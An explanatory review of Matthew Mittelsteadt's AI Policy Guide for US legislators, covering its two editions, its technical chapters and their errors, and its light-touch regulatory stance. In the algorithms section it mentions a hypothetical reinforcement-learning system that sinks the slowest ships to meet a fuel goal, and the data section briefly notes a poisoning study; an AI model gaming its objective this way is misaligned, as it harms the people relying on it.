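# Matthew Mittelsteadt's AI Policy Guide for legislators (Mercatus Center)

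## What the guide is, who wrote it and who has used it

The AI Policy Guide is an introduction to artificial intelligence for US policymakers. Matthew Mittelsteadt wrote it while he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. It is available as a website and as a downloadable study of about 70 pages. Both versions explain what AI is, what problems it raises for government, and how its three main inputs work (data, microchips and algorithms, which Mittelsteadt calls the AI triad). A good part of the text covers machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

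The guide is meant for officials of every kind, including those who don't think of themselves as working on technology. Mittelsteadt's reason, given in *AI Policy Guide*, the website's landing page, is that people want different things from AI. One designer may want the safest possible system and another the least biased, and these goals can conflict with each other and with what a legislature wants. Any law on AI therefore favours some goals over others, and he thinks that only people who know a given field can see which goals are at stake in it. To show how many fields are involved, *Artificial Intelligence* (Mittelsteadt 2024), the revised edition of the study, lists an example for each of the fifteen federal departments. The Department of Veterans Affairs has used AI to predict how COVID-19 patients would fare, the Interior Department uses it to analyse wildlife, and the Treasury uses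 it against illicit finance.

Mercatus scholars assess proposed federal rules and advise policymakers, and they tend to trust markets more than new regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) covered the subject for the centre six years before the guide appeared. In its summary of that paper, Mercatus compared AI with the commercial internet of the 1990s and hoped that policymakers would become "champions of pro-growth policies" while keeping an appropriate level of oversight. It treated job losses from automation as "creative destruction", in which other work emerges. Mittelsteadt's newsletter, *Digital Spirits*, belongs to the same tradition. In its Sidestack directory entry, he describes his writing as "Exploring classical liberalism in the AI age". Classical liberalism puts individual liberty and free markets first and favours limited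 government.

Mercatus states on its special studies that the views are the authors' own. The centre's leaning matters little for an account of how a chip works, more for the choice of policy questions, and most for the companion papers, in which Mittelsteadt argues for a light-touch approach where government would rely on existing law and add AI rules only where someone has shown a specific need.

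### Two editions and a website

Mercatus first published the study on February 16, 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The exact date comes from Mittelsteadt and Skorup (2023), *Comments Urging a Sectoral Approach to AI and Cloud Services Competition*, a filing to the Federal Trade Commission with the whole 2023 edition attached. Mittelsteadt already mentions an "ever evolving website" in the abstract of that edition, so the study and the website were a single project from the start. The website used the 2023 text for a while. An older version of its first chapter, the Mercatus Center's *An AI Paradigm Shift*, has the same opening as the 2023 edition, which says that "artificial intelligence" used to bring Alexa and Siri to mind. Mercatus updated the website in September 2024 and issued the revised edition, the website's downloadable form, that October.

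The two editions have the same seven chapters, followed by a glossary and notes, but Mittelsteadt rewrote much of the first chapter for the 2024 edition. It no longer mentions Alexa and Siri, and now begins with the surprise that ChatGPT caused. He adds that the surprise came when it did because three things became available together around 2020: algorithms that kept improving as they grew larger, very large stores of data, and chips fast enough to process that data. In his list of recent achievements, he replaces two programming systems, AlphaCode and Codex, with GraphCast, which forecasts ten days of weather in under a minute, and a candidate drug for a lung disease that came out of Insilico Medicine's AI systems. He also corrects the 2023 edition's statement that the image generator Stable Diffusion was released by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and credits Stability AI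 instead.

He left other passages unchanged, and some of them were out of date. In the list of federal departments, he still describes the Commerce Department as "developing" a risk management framework for AI. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology had published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023, before the guide's first edition came out.

In 2023 Mittelsteadt wrote that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for good governance, and that Silicon Valley, which understands the technology better than most legislators do, had reached no consensus on how to govern it either. In the revised edition he says only that knowledge is a first step and no cure-all. The longer passage was more useful because it showed the limit of the whole project, which is that two legislators who both understand neural networks can still want opposite laws.

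It is safest to read the guide as a document from autumn 2024. Mercatus describes the website as a "continually updated resource", but in May 2025 the landing page was still dated September 2024. It also still introduced Mittelsteadt as a Mercatus scholar, three months after another institute announced that he had joined it.

### The lesson of the image generators

Mittelsteadt makes his case for the guide with an episode from the summer of 2022, when DALL-E mini, an open-source imitation of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, spread across social media. Its pictures were impressive but often comically wrong, and people could tell themselves that convincing AI images were still some way off. Within weeks, OpenAI gave many more users access to the full DALL-E 2, Midjourney's generator produced covers for *The Economist*, and Stable Diffusion came out.

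Engineers had trained the image generators on large numbers of pictures scraped from online galleries, often without the artists' consent. Prominent digital artists then found that anyone could produce near-perfect imitations of their style. Officials who dealt with copyright and the media faced questions about consent, privacy and ownership that they had hardly thought about a few months earlier.

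In an interview late that year, a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force, a federal body that Mittelsteadt calls the nation's top AI policy advisory panel, had not heard of the dispute. He blames the panel's make-up. Nearly all its members were computer scientists, because government had treated AI as a technical specialty. With people from the arts on the panel, he suggests, artists might have had a say in the solutions. He adds that to foresee the dispute, officials also had to know how developers gather training data and what kind of data they need. The delay mattered because developers had by then released many of the generators as open source, so no single company controlled the code any longer, and artists may have little recourse.

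This works well as an illustration but is weak evidence, because it rests on one interview with one person. Mittelsteadt also thinks the rest of the task force probably didn't know about the quarrel over artists' rights, but he presents this as a guess. The task force had a narrower job than his description suggests. Congress created it to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, so the quarrel was fairly remote from its work. A member's ignorance of it is therefore weaker evidence about federal AI policy than he wants it to be.

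The point about depth is more convincing. Developers were training image generators on scraped pictures well before the results were good enough to threaten anyone's living. An official who knew that, and knew something about how illustrators earn money, had a fair chance of raising the question early. Few people in government knew both, and Mittelsteadt set out to narrow that gap.

### Two levels of reading

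Mittelsteadt divides understanding of AI into two levels. A person at Level 1 can discuss AI as a concept and speculate about its effects, but cannot get into the details of a problem or think of a specific remedy. A person at Level 2 knows in outline how the technology works and what it consists of. That person knows how a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) functions, but could not write the code for one. Mittelsteadt compares this with economics, because every policy expert needs a working knowledge of it but does not need to be an economist.

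Mittelsteadt's goal is Level 2, because officials depend on engineers to tell them what a system does. He wants officials to "meet engineers halfway", which means having the confidence to ask the right questions and the ability to follow the answers and challenge the expert.

The chapters on AI and its inputs follow this division, with parts headed Level 1 and Level 2 in the 2023 edition and Fundamentals and Deeper Dive in the revised edition. A busy reader can skip every Deeper Dive and still read about each part of the AI triad. In the chapter on data, the Fundamentals cover the volume and variety of data, the speed at which they arrive, how organisations manage them, and bias. The Deeper Dive covers data standards and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that trick or corrupt an AI system. The second level of the microchips chapter includes chip design and manufacturing,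 and that of the algorithms chapter consists of about six pages on artificial neurons, the units that make up a neural network. The chapter on policy challenges is not divided this way.

The main text is fewer than fifty pages long, and reading it won't enable anyone to audit an AI model. It might well be enough for a member of Congress to notice when a witness at a hearing has answered a different question from the one asked, which is valuable. Mercatus promises only a start. Its two-page summary for busy readers, *Artificial Intelligence*, advises them to supplement the guide with expertise in the particular application. An official who oversees medical devices, for example, would still have to learn how hospitals use them.

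### The author

Mittelsteadt came to AI from public policy and computer security. The Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt*, a staff biography, lists a bachelor's degree in economics from St. Olaf College, a master's in public administration from Syracuse University and a master's in cybersecurity from New York University. According to the Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt*, he also studied Russian and worked in healthcare IT. Before Mercatus, he was a fellow at the Institute of Security, Policy, and Law. He wrote there about arms control and about AI policy for the courts, according to *Matthew Mittelsteadt* from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank. He was the technologist of Mercatus's AI and Progress program, and the Fraser Institute lists him as its director.

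Mittelsteadt has the training of a technically literate policy analyst, which suits an explanatory guide well enough. None of his degrees is in machine learning, so the authority of the technical chapters has to come more from their accuracy and sources than from his name.

In February 2025 Mittelsteadt moved to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, as a technology policy research fellow. The institute announced the appointment in *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025), dated 20 February. Its biography of him lists cybersecurity, AI and quantum computing among his subjects.

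### Who has used it

In June 2023, Mittelsteadt and Skorup, then colleagues at Mercatus, attached the 2023 edition of the guide to their comment to the Federal Trade Commission, which had asked the public about the business practices of cloud computing companies. They said the guide addressed several of the commission's questions about AI. Anyone may submit such a comment, so the guide's presence in the docket doesn't show that the agency's staff read it or acted on it.

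According to Mittelsteadt's Mercatus Center biography, the *New York Times*, Bloomberg, *Foreign Policy* and *Politico* have cited his writing, and his Fraser Institute biography adds the *Boston Globe*. Neither biography links any of these citations to the guide. In the same years he also wrote a newsletter, opinion pieces for *The Hill* and *Noema*, and policy briefs on subjects such as critical infrastructure, and reporters could have been citing any of these. When the Cato Institute introduced him, it listed an essay in *Noema*, an article in *The Hill* and a newsletter post about AI agents as notable work, but did not include the guide.

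Citations by the guide's intended readers would count most, such as a committee report that names it, a paper by the Congressional Research Service (which prepares research for members of Congress), or a state legislature's reading list. Mercatus mentions no such citations in the biography or on the guide's landing page. That is weak evidence either way, since a staff member can learn a great deal from a primer and never cite it, but it gives no basis for saying that the guide influenced any particular bill or rule.

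## How the guide explains AI, and how well the explanation holds up

Mittelsteadt treats artificial intelligence as a goal. Engineers want to build something intelligent, and they use whatever technology works best at the time, which is now mostly machine learning. What counts as AI also changes. In their filing to the Federal Trade Commission, Mittelsteadt and Skorup cite a 2008 magazine article that counted Roomba vacuum cleaners, Mars rovers and Marriott's hotel booking software as AI, and few technologists would call them that today. This explanation is useful for legislators because a law that defines AI by today's methods may miss whatever replaces them. Mittelsteadt isn't consistent about it, though. In his abstract he denies that AI is a "monolithic general-purpose technology", but in his conclusion he calls it "this general-purpose technology".

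Mittelsteadt takes his legal definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans. The system perceives its surroundings, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options. Engineers call this last step inference, and Mittelsteadt considers it the core of every AI system. When someone asks Alexa for a song, for example, the software infers the title from the sound of the words and plays the closest match in its database.

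Mittelsteadt is grateful to Congress for settling the definition of AI in 2020, but Congress had already put a different one into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The White House budget office chose the older definition in 2024 for its rules on how agencies use AI. That definition covers, among other things, systems designed to think or act like a human, a goal that Mittelsteadt finds missing from the 2020 text. Anyone drafting a bill would want to know that they can choose between the two.

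The AI triad comes from Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written for a research centre at Georgetown University. Buchanan summarises it in one sentence: "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Mittelsteadt replaces computing power with microchips. This makes the chapter more concrete, but computing power also depends on how many chips a company owns, how long it runs them and whether it can get the electricity. The triad is still useful for sorting proposals: a privacy law acts on data, a factory subsidy on chips, and a requirement to audit models mostly on algorithms.

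### Data

Mittelsteadt describes data by their volume, variety and velocity (the speed at which organisations generate, distribute and collect them). His main example of volume is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that researchers introduced in 2009. He attributes the improved accuracy of programs using ImageNet, from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, which was better than the average person, to the size of the collection. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the training set for the ImageNet competition stayed much the same size over those five years. Most of the improvement came from deep neural networks and the graphics chips that made them practical, so the example illustrates the whole triad better than it illustrates data alone.

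He then gives AlphaZero as a sign that AI may need less data in future. DeepMind's program mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, but it still used plenty of data, which it generated by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In the revised edition he adds that few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, is rare. However, his notes cite OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, which reports this ability in a language model.

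Mittelsteadt is better on data variety and bias. Facial recognition systems trained on too narrow a range of faces misidentify nonwhite people at significantly higher rates. Adding old data can also make a system worse. For example, inflation figures from before 1971, when the dollar was still tied to gold, may mislead a model of later inflation. He defines bias broadly, as the gap between the outcomes people want and the outcomes they measure, and he points out that it isn't always harmful, since a chatbot with a pompous academic tone may still be a good research tool. Someone always decides, knowingly or not, how much bias is acceptable before a system goes into use, and an official can ask who made that decision.

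The more advanced part of the chapter has some of Mittelsteadt's best examples. Image compression, which discards detail to shrink a file, has caused AI systems to misread mammograms completely. In one study, a single altered training picture made a system misclassify thousands of others. Healthcare AI has developed slowly partly because hospitals keep incompatible records, and Mittelsteadt asks how government could set standards that make data easier to combine without harming privacy or locking in a format that later proves to be a poor choice.

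This chapter is also where the revision is most useful. In the 2023 edition, Mittelsteadt wrote that people must attach all labels to training data by hand. In 2024, he reported that AI had written 95% of the captions in the training data for OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

### Chips

A chip computes with transistors, tiny switches that either let current pass (a 1) or block it (a 0). Mittelsteadt orders the main types of chip from most flexible to fastest. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, is the most flexible. The graphics processing unit (GPU) is next. It can do many matrix multiplications at once, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of these simple calculations on grids of numbers. In the revised edition, he compares a CPU to an expert chef who can cook anything but serves only a few dishes a night, and a GPU to an army of fast-food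 cooks. The last two types are the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose circuits are permanent.

In both editions, Mittelsteadt says that FPGAs and ASICs have the AI software hard-coded into their silicon. This is wrong for the ASICs that matter most in AI. Their circuits are permanent, but they usually fix only a type of calculation, while the program and the model's learned values load from memory. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is an ASIC built for matrix multiplication, and Google runs many different models on it. DeepMind used these chips to train AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. A reader who trusted the guide here might think that an ASIC becomes useless when its model goes out of date, or that only GPUs matter for training. Either belief would be a poor basis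 for deciding which chips companies may sell abroad.

The guide's account of the supply chain is sounder. As of 2022, factories in Taiwan made 85% of leading-edge chips and factories in South Korea made the other 15%. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so the 2022 shares are out of date, but the dependence on a few suppliers remains. Mittelsteadt asks how the United States can hedge against a Chinese threat to Taiwan and how to detect a counterfeit or compromised chip.

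Mittelsteadt treats this concentration only as a weakness, but it also gives governments leverage, because they can count and restrict chips far more easily than data or code. The United States has used that leverage since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips, but the revised edition doesn't mention these export controls.

### Algorithms and the loan applicant

Mittelsteadt describes training as guessing and checking. In supervised learning, the model might receive a picture of an apple and guess "pear". The label gives the right answer, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that shape its output. After many rounds, the guesses become good enough to use. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries things out and receives a reward for progress towards a goal. He warns that such a system, told to get a group of ships somewhere with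 the least fuel, might sink the slowest ones. This example is about as close as he comes to discussing loss of control of AI, which is absent from his policy questions.

Mittelsteadt explains neural networks with a program that recognises faces. Some neurons respond to simple features such as an eye, and later neurons combine two eyes into a pair. Each connection has a weight, so an eye counts for a lot and a freckle for very little. He says training tunes each neuron to one specific pattern. This was a simplification in 2024, when the standard view among researchers was that many neurons mix unrelated concepts. Researchers have found some neurons that do fit his description, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond to curves at a particular angle and to little else.

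The policy question in this chapter is whether government should rely on decisions that nobody can explain, for instance in criminal sentencing. Mittelsteadt wants officials to be able to follow what happens inside a model, so he works through a single neuron by hand.

A bank wants to sort loan applicants into prime and subprime borrowers. The neuron receives four numbers about each applicant: whether they have a savings account (1 or 0), how many dependents they have, how many deposits they make each month, and their income bracket from 1 to 7. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds a bias, here a fixed number that makes "prime" easier or harder to reach. (This has nothing to do with bias in the sense of unfairness.) A total of 1 or more means prime. The applicant has a savings account, no dependents, two deposits and the highest income:

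2 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 7 − 15 = 0

So the neuron outputs "subprime". Now suppose that this is a training example and the right answer was "prime". The algorithm has to change the weights, and Mittelsteadt supplies a new set:

2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 10 × 7 − 15 = 63

The applicant is now prime, but Mittelsteadt explains the result wrongly. He says that 63 exceeds the threshold of 15, but he has already subtracted the 15 and should compare 63 with 1. The mistake doesn't change this applicant's result, but an applicant with a total of 10 after the subtraction would be "subprime" by his comparison and "prime" by his own rule.

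The bigger weakness is that the new weights come from nowhere. He leaves out the mathematics "for the sake of simplicity and sanity", but his example is a perceptron, a type of neuron from the 1950s, and the standard rule for training one needs only addition. When the neuron wrongly outputs "subprime", the algorithm adds each input to its own weight and adds 1 to the bias (this is with a step size of 1; a smaller step would make smaller changes). The weight on savings goes from 2 to 3, the weight on deposits from 3 to 5, the weight on income from 1 to 8, and the bias from −15 to −14. The weight on dependents stays at 10, because this applicant has none and that input played no part in the mistake. The new total is:

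3 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 5 × 2 + 8 × 7 − 14 = 55

In Mittelsteadt's version the weight on dependents drops from 10 to 1, and under this rule nothing in the application could have caused that.

Both sets of new weights also overshoot. With Mittelsteadt's weights, anyone in the second-lowest income bracket is classed as prime even with no savings account and no deposits, since 10 × 2 − 15 = 5. The perceptron rule's weights have much the same effect, since 8 × 2 − 14 = 2. This is fine after a single correction, because the next time the neuron classes a bad borrower as prime, the weights will be pushed back down. They settle only after many such corrections. Mittelsteadt could have used this to show why training takes so much data, with no harder arithmetic than the guide already uses.

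Large modern networks learn by a related method, gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was. Mittelsteadt describes loss correctly in the main text, but in the glossary of both editions he defines it as the difference between "the correct outcome and the desired outcome", which would normally be zero.

Mittelsteadt improved this chapter in the 2024 revision by adding a section on generative AI, which briefly explains large language models, hallucinations (confident but false output) and the transformer, the design behind most of these systems. He also added diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. However, the new illustration of a decision tree is worse than the old one because it doesn't classify anything. It shows what a hungry person might do about dinner, while the 2023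 edition's tree sorted foods by asking whether they contained protein and whether they came from animals.

A more serious gap is that Mittelsteadt begins the revised edition with ChatGPT but never explains how a language model writes. It predicts the next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. He gives several pages to a neuron that sorts loan applicants but only a few paragraphs to the systems that made his readers curious about AI. He says hallucinations will probably never disappear entirely, and readers would see why much more easily if they knew that a model predicts a likely continuation of the text, which may be false.

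### Measuring how good a system is

Mittelsteadt makes a good case against judging AI by accuracy alone. If one patient in 100 has a deadly virus, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but useless. He recommends two other measures, precision and recall, but wrongly defines recall as the share of a model's negative results that are true negatives. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. The error is in the main text and glossary of both editions, and in the Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* (2024), the matching chapter of the website.

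Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 are sick. A test flags 60 people, and 40 of those are sick.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 970 correct results out of 1,000 people | 97% |
| Precision | 40 sick people out of 60 flagged | 67% |
| Recall | 40 sick people found out of 50 | 80% |
| "Recall" as the guide defines it | 930 healthy people out of 940 not flagged | 99% |

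The measure in the last row is called negative predictive value, not recall. The test misses one sick person in five, but an official using the guide's definition would see 99% and be satisfied. In Mittelsteadt's own example, the program that always answers "healthy" scores 99% on his version of recall, the same as its accuracy, while its true recall is zero. This is the mistake in the guide most likely to do harm, because he tells aid officials to use the measure when they want to be sure that sick people get treatment.

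Mittelsteadt's advice on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, has held up much better. He says a good score shows only that a system can do that particular test. His main worry was that the results might not carry over to the real world, where a program that does well on ImageNet's pictures may still struggle with a live camera. A score can also misrepresent how well a model does on the test itself, because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. An official should therefore ask a vendor how many times it ran the benchmark as well as what the score was.

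### What has changed since 2024

In the revised edition, Mittelsteadt writes that "today, all AI systems can be categorized as artificial narrow intelligence," meaning that they have a limited set of functions and can't do anything outside their training. He had written "nearly all" in the 2023 edition, so he strengthened the claim as it was becoming harder to defend. He also contradicts it a few pages earlier, where he says that more general-purpose systems are emerging.

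The claim was doubtful in 2024 and cannot be defended now. General-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini write software, translate between languages, answer legal questions and solve mathematics problems, without a separate system for each. Mittelsteadt defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to pursue a variety of goals and tasks in a variety of contexts, though not necessarily equally well. These models meet that definition, and ChatGPT arguably did when he was revising the guide. Many AI companies use a stricter definition, which requires a system to match people in every area.

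The guide omits two developments. One is reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, so their ability depends on the computing power used for each question as well as the computing power used in training. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, the same month Mercatus last updated the website, so Mittelsteadt can hardly be blamed for leaving it out. The omission still matters a good deal for policy, because a rule based only on the computing power used in training will miss part of what makes a model capable.

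The other omission is the language-model agent, a model that works in a loop. It reads files, runs programs, looks at the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. In Mittelsteadt's basic picture, an AI system takes in data and produces a prediction for a person to use or a machine to act on. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Officials who buy or oversee agents need to know what the software is allowed to do, who checks its work along the way and who is responsible for any damage it causes, none of which the guide covers.

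## The guide's policy questions and the case for light-touch regulation

In the guide, Mittelsteadt explains the technology so that legislators can make better decisions about it, but he seldom tells them what to decide. Nearly all of the 69 numbered items in the revised edition's policy chapter are questions. He gives advice only in passing, as when he recommends vigilance about overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, because nobody has an easy fix for it. He also tells officials to take artificial general intelligence seriously even if they think it is far off or impossible. He answers the larger questions in the papers he signed in 2023 and 2024, where he argues for a light-touch approach.

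### Five groups of questions

In the first group, on research and innovation, Mittelsteadt asks whether some basic research on AI chips would never happen without government support. This is a good test for a subsidy, since public money achieves little if a company would have done the work anyway. In the group on inputs, such as raw materials, skilled people and data, he asks how new companies can compete with large technology firms that have collected user data for years. Under quality control, he describes pulse oximeters that are less accurate for dark-skinned patients and an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured men, then asks whether any level of bias is acceptable.

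The fourth group is about externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a chip factory. He includes lost jobs, which could affect the more than three million truckers in the United States, and asks how agencies could change or remove regulations that protect some kinds of work from automation. In the last group, security and safety, he asks how a government could verify an arms control agreement on autonomous weapons. This is hard because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles.

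Some of the wording leans towards markets. Mittelsteadt asks whether mandatory audits would put an undue burden on innovation, but he doesn't ask how the public might be harmed if nobody audited these systems. His question about truckers treats the regulations as an obstacle, although a rule that requires a human driver may exist for safety. Other questions lean the opposite way. He asks whether government should use sentencing algorithms without knowing if racial bias affects their decisions, and few readers would say yes. He also asks which recycling standards would work, which assumes there should be some. The overall lean is mild, and a careful staff member could correct for it by asking what happens if government does nothing.

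The omissions are a bigger problem. Neither edition has a question about loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals and its operators can't correct or stop it, or about people using AI to make biological weapons. His closest questions are about what role humans play in controlling autonomous weapons and, in the revised edition, what risks open-source models pose. He knew about the first problem, because his glossary defines alignment as the correspondence of AI systems with generally accepted human values and adds that misalignment may be "inherent to all AI systems". It is odd that he never asks what government should do about it. He had reason to consider the second problem too, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he summarises in the revised chapter, had provisions on biological risks. He does warn that his list is incomplete, but a committee that planned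 its hearings from it would cover data formats and recycling and might miss two of the dangers that worry AI researchers most.

### What changed between the editions

The 2023 edition had 55 numbered items. Mittelsteadt added more than he removed, and he also softened some of the wording.

| Subject | 2023 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Public research money | How will it crowd out private funding? | How might it crowd out private funding or add to it? |
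| Trade | How can the US open trade with new markets and liberalise global trade? | How can the US trade openly with new markets? |
| Rare minerals | How can the US counter China's takeover of deposits? | How can the US secure access, and could other materials replace them? |
| Externalities | Is there a Coasian approach? | No such question |
| Who regulates | No question | Should there be one AI agency, or should existing agencies do the work? |
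| Open source | No question | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, and could anyone enforce rules on anonymous developers? |
| Copyright | No question | How can the law balance artists' rights, fair use and innovation? |
| Generated content | No question | What might be off limits, and who is liable for harm? |

The additions clearly improve the chapter. The 2023 version had no question about whether to create a new AI agency or rely on existing ones, which is one of the first choices anyone drafting a broad AI bill has to make. It also had no question about copyright, although Mittelsteadt had used the artists' dispute to justify the guide.

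"Coasian" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often settle an externality by bargaining if the law is clear about who holds which right and bargaining costs little. Suppose that noise from a data centre costs its neighbours $50,000 a year, and quieter fans would cost the company $30,000 a year. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the company will buy the fans, because compensation would cost more. If the company has a right to make noise, the neighbours can pay it between $30,000 and $50,000 a year to install them. The company installs the fans in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for them. Bargaining works much less well for carbon emissions, which affect too many people for them ever to bargain as a group.

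The question was reasonable, but Mittelsteadt never explained the term, and the only alternative he offered was to minimise the burden of regulation. He left out pollution taxes and ordinary pollution limits. The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges*, an older version of the website's chapter, includes the same question.

He also changed one of the conclusion's three examples of goals that an AI designer might have. In 2023 they were safety, less bias and "liberalism". The revised edition replaces "liberalism" with "national security", though the website's landing page still has "liberalism". He gives no reason. "Liberalism" was a poor choice for a congressional audience, since many American readers would take it to mean the politics of the left, while Mittelsteadt probably meant the classical liberalism of his newsletter. National security is an easier goal for both parties to accept,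 and there is little reason to read more into the change.

The revised chapter describes existing law better, including the Federal Communications Commission's ruling that a law on robocalls already covers AI-generated voices. But Mittelsteadt writes that no state had passed a broad AI bill, though Colorado had enacted one in May 2024, five months before the revised edition came out.

### The case against regulating AI as a single thing

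Mittelsteadt's policy view derives from the 2017 Mercatus paper, in which Thierer and colleagues defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. They contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their product is harmless. They wanted government to restrain innovation in advance only as a last resort, to act on evidence instead of worst-case scenarios, and to prefer education, social norms, self-regulation and existing law to new controls. But they thought more public oversight might be appropriate for software used in policing and sentencing.

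The guide's best point is that caution can also harm people. It cites a Mercatus estimate that if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5%, an additional 15,500 people would die on the roads over 31 years. However, the estimate depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers, which is what a safety regulator would want to establish.

Thierer and colleagues use the internet as their historical evidence. The European Union adopted strict rules on personal data in 1995, while the Clinton administration decided in 1997 that the private sector should lead. By 2015, eleven of the twenty leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU. Thierer and colleagues blame much of this gap on European regulation, but they also report a growing consensus that it is largely cultural, because Americans are more willing to take risks and to forgive failure. Since culture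 could also explain the gap, the comparison can't show how much of it came from regulation.

In their June 2023 filing to the Federal Trade Commission, Mittelsteadt and Skorup urged a sectoral approach, in which government regulates AI by its use in each field, through that field's agencies and laws. They first argued that what counts as AI keeps changing, and quoted John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." They doubted that people would still count ChatGPT or facial recognition as AI in ten years, and expected endless disputes about the scope of any law that regulated AI as such.

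Congress can still define AI, and Mittelsteadt welcomes its 2020 definition in the guide. But that definition comes from a law on research and coordination, where a vague boundary does little damage. In a law that puts duties on everything called AI, the same vagueness could bring a robot vacuum cleaner under rules written for facial recognition.

Their example of bias is stronger than the argument about definitions. Racial bias is a critical problem when the Transportation Security Administration uses facial recognition at airports, but it's irrelevant to software that balances the load on a power grid. A single rule on bias would be too weak for the airport or pointless for the grid. Mittelsteadt and Skorup add that much of the necessary law already exists, in product liability, antitrust and the common law. For example, a bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether a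 clerk or a model makes the decision.

Someone can agree that "AI" covers too many things without wanting a purely sectoral approach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about search engines, chatbots, pricing algorithms and robots, and warns that lawmakers without a clear goal may be overwhelmed. It recommends starting from one of six kinds of harm, then choosing how to intervene and which actor in the AI industry to target. That actor could be the hospital or bank that uses a model, or the company that built it.

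The sectoral approach works best when each AI system has one job. Thierer and colleagues wrongly predicted that most AI would remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades. A flaw in one general-purpose model may now appear in a hospital, a law firm and a power company at the same time. The health, legal and energy authorities would each see only their own part of the problem, and none would be responsible for the model.

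In *Critical Risks* (2024), a policy brief on infrastructure, Mittelsteadt warned that companies that adapt a general-purpose model for special purposes can carry its weaknesses into each new system. He also noted that developers often find such weaknesses only after expensive training, and may have to retrain the model to fix them. This is an argument for paying attention to the original developer, but he didn't draw that conclusion.

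### Four principles and a menu of options

*Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a brief for federal leaders that he developed with Dean Ball, then also a Mercatus scholar, sets out his own programme most fully. It begins with Thomas Edison's first light bulbs, which lasted from a few hours to a few days when gas lamps lasted months. By 1930 most American factories, offices and homes had electricity. Mittelsteadt argues that nobody in 1879 could have written sensible rules for 1930, and that today's worries about AI may likewise be the wrong ones.

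He therefore wants agile agencies, with enough staff and money to respond to surprises and fewer internal rules to slow them down. He also wants officials to look for an engineering solution before they write a regulation, and to check that the agency has the technical tools to enforce any regulation it writes. A ban on unlabelled AI-generated images, for instance, achieves little if nobody can identify them.

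The third principle is diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across the economy. The iPhone changed society only after millions of developers could build for it, and Mittelsteadt argues that people also discover a technology's dangers by using it widely. He objects to proposals that developers certify their models as free of risk before release, because no laboratory test could show this. The objection is fair, but his only source for such proposals is an article by Ball about a California bill that covered only a limited set of very severe harms.

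Much of the light-touch case depends on this idea of learning from use. The idea is persuasive for a customer service chatbot, because the company can find and correct wrong answers while the harm is still tolerable, but much less so for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, where the first failure might do more harm than all the earlier benefits could offset. Ball has since faced the same difficulty. According to Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a recent post of his weighs the risks of highly capable systems in cyber operations and biosecurity against the strong case for avoiding broad regulation in advance.

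The last principle is to regulate conduct rather than models. Conduct rules apply to what people do, such as fraud or theft, whatever tool they use. Fraud has been illegal for centuries and will still be illegal when today's models are obsolete. Conduct rules also don't burden honest users. However, they can be enforced only if the offender can be identified. In the guide, Mittelsteadt asks how regulations on open-source AI could apply to anonymous actors, and conduct rules have the same problem. A partial answer in the brief is federal funding for forensic tools that could trace generated content to a model or to the people behind it.

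Mittelsteadt applies these principles in eleven options. Three are about clarifying the law, six are about state capacity (the staff, money, tools and workable procedures that let agencies act), and two are about measurement.

### The regulatory map

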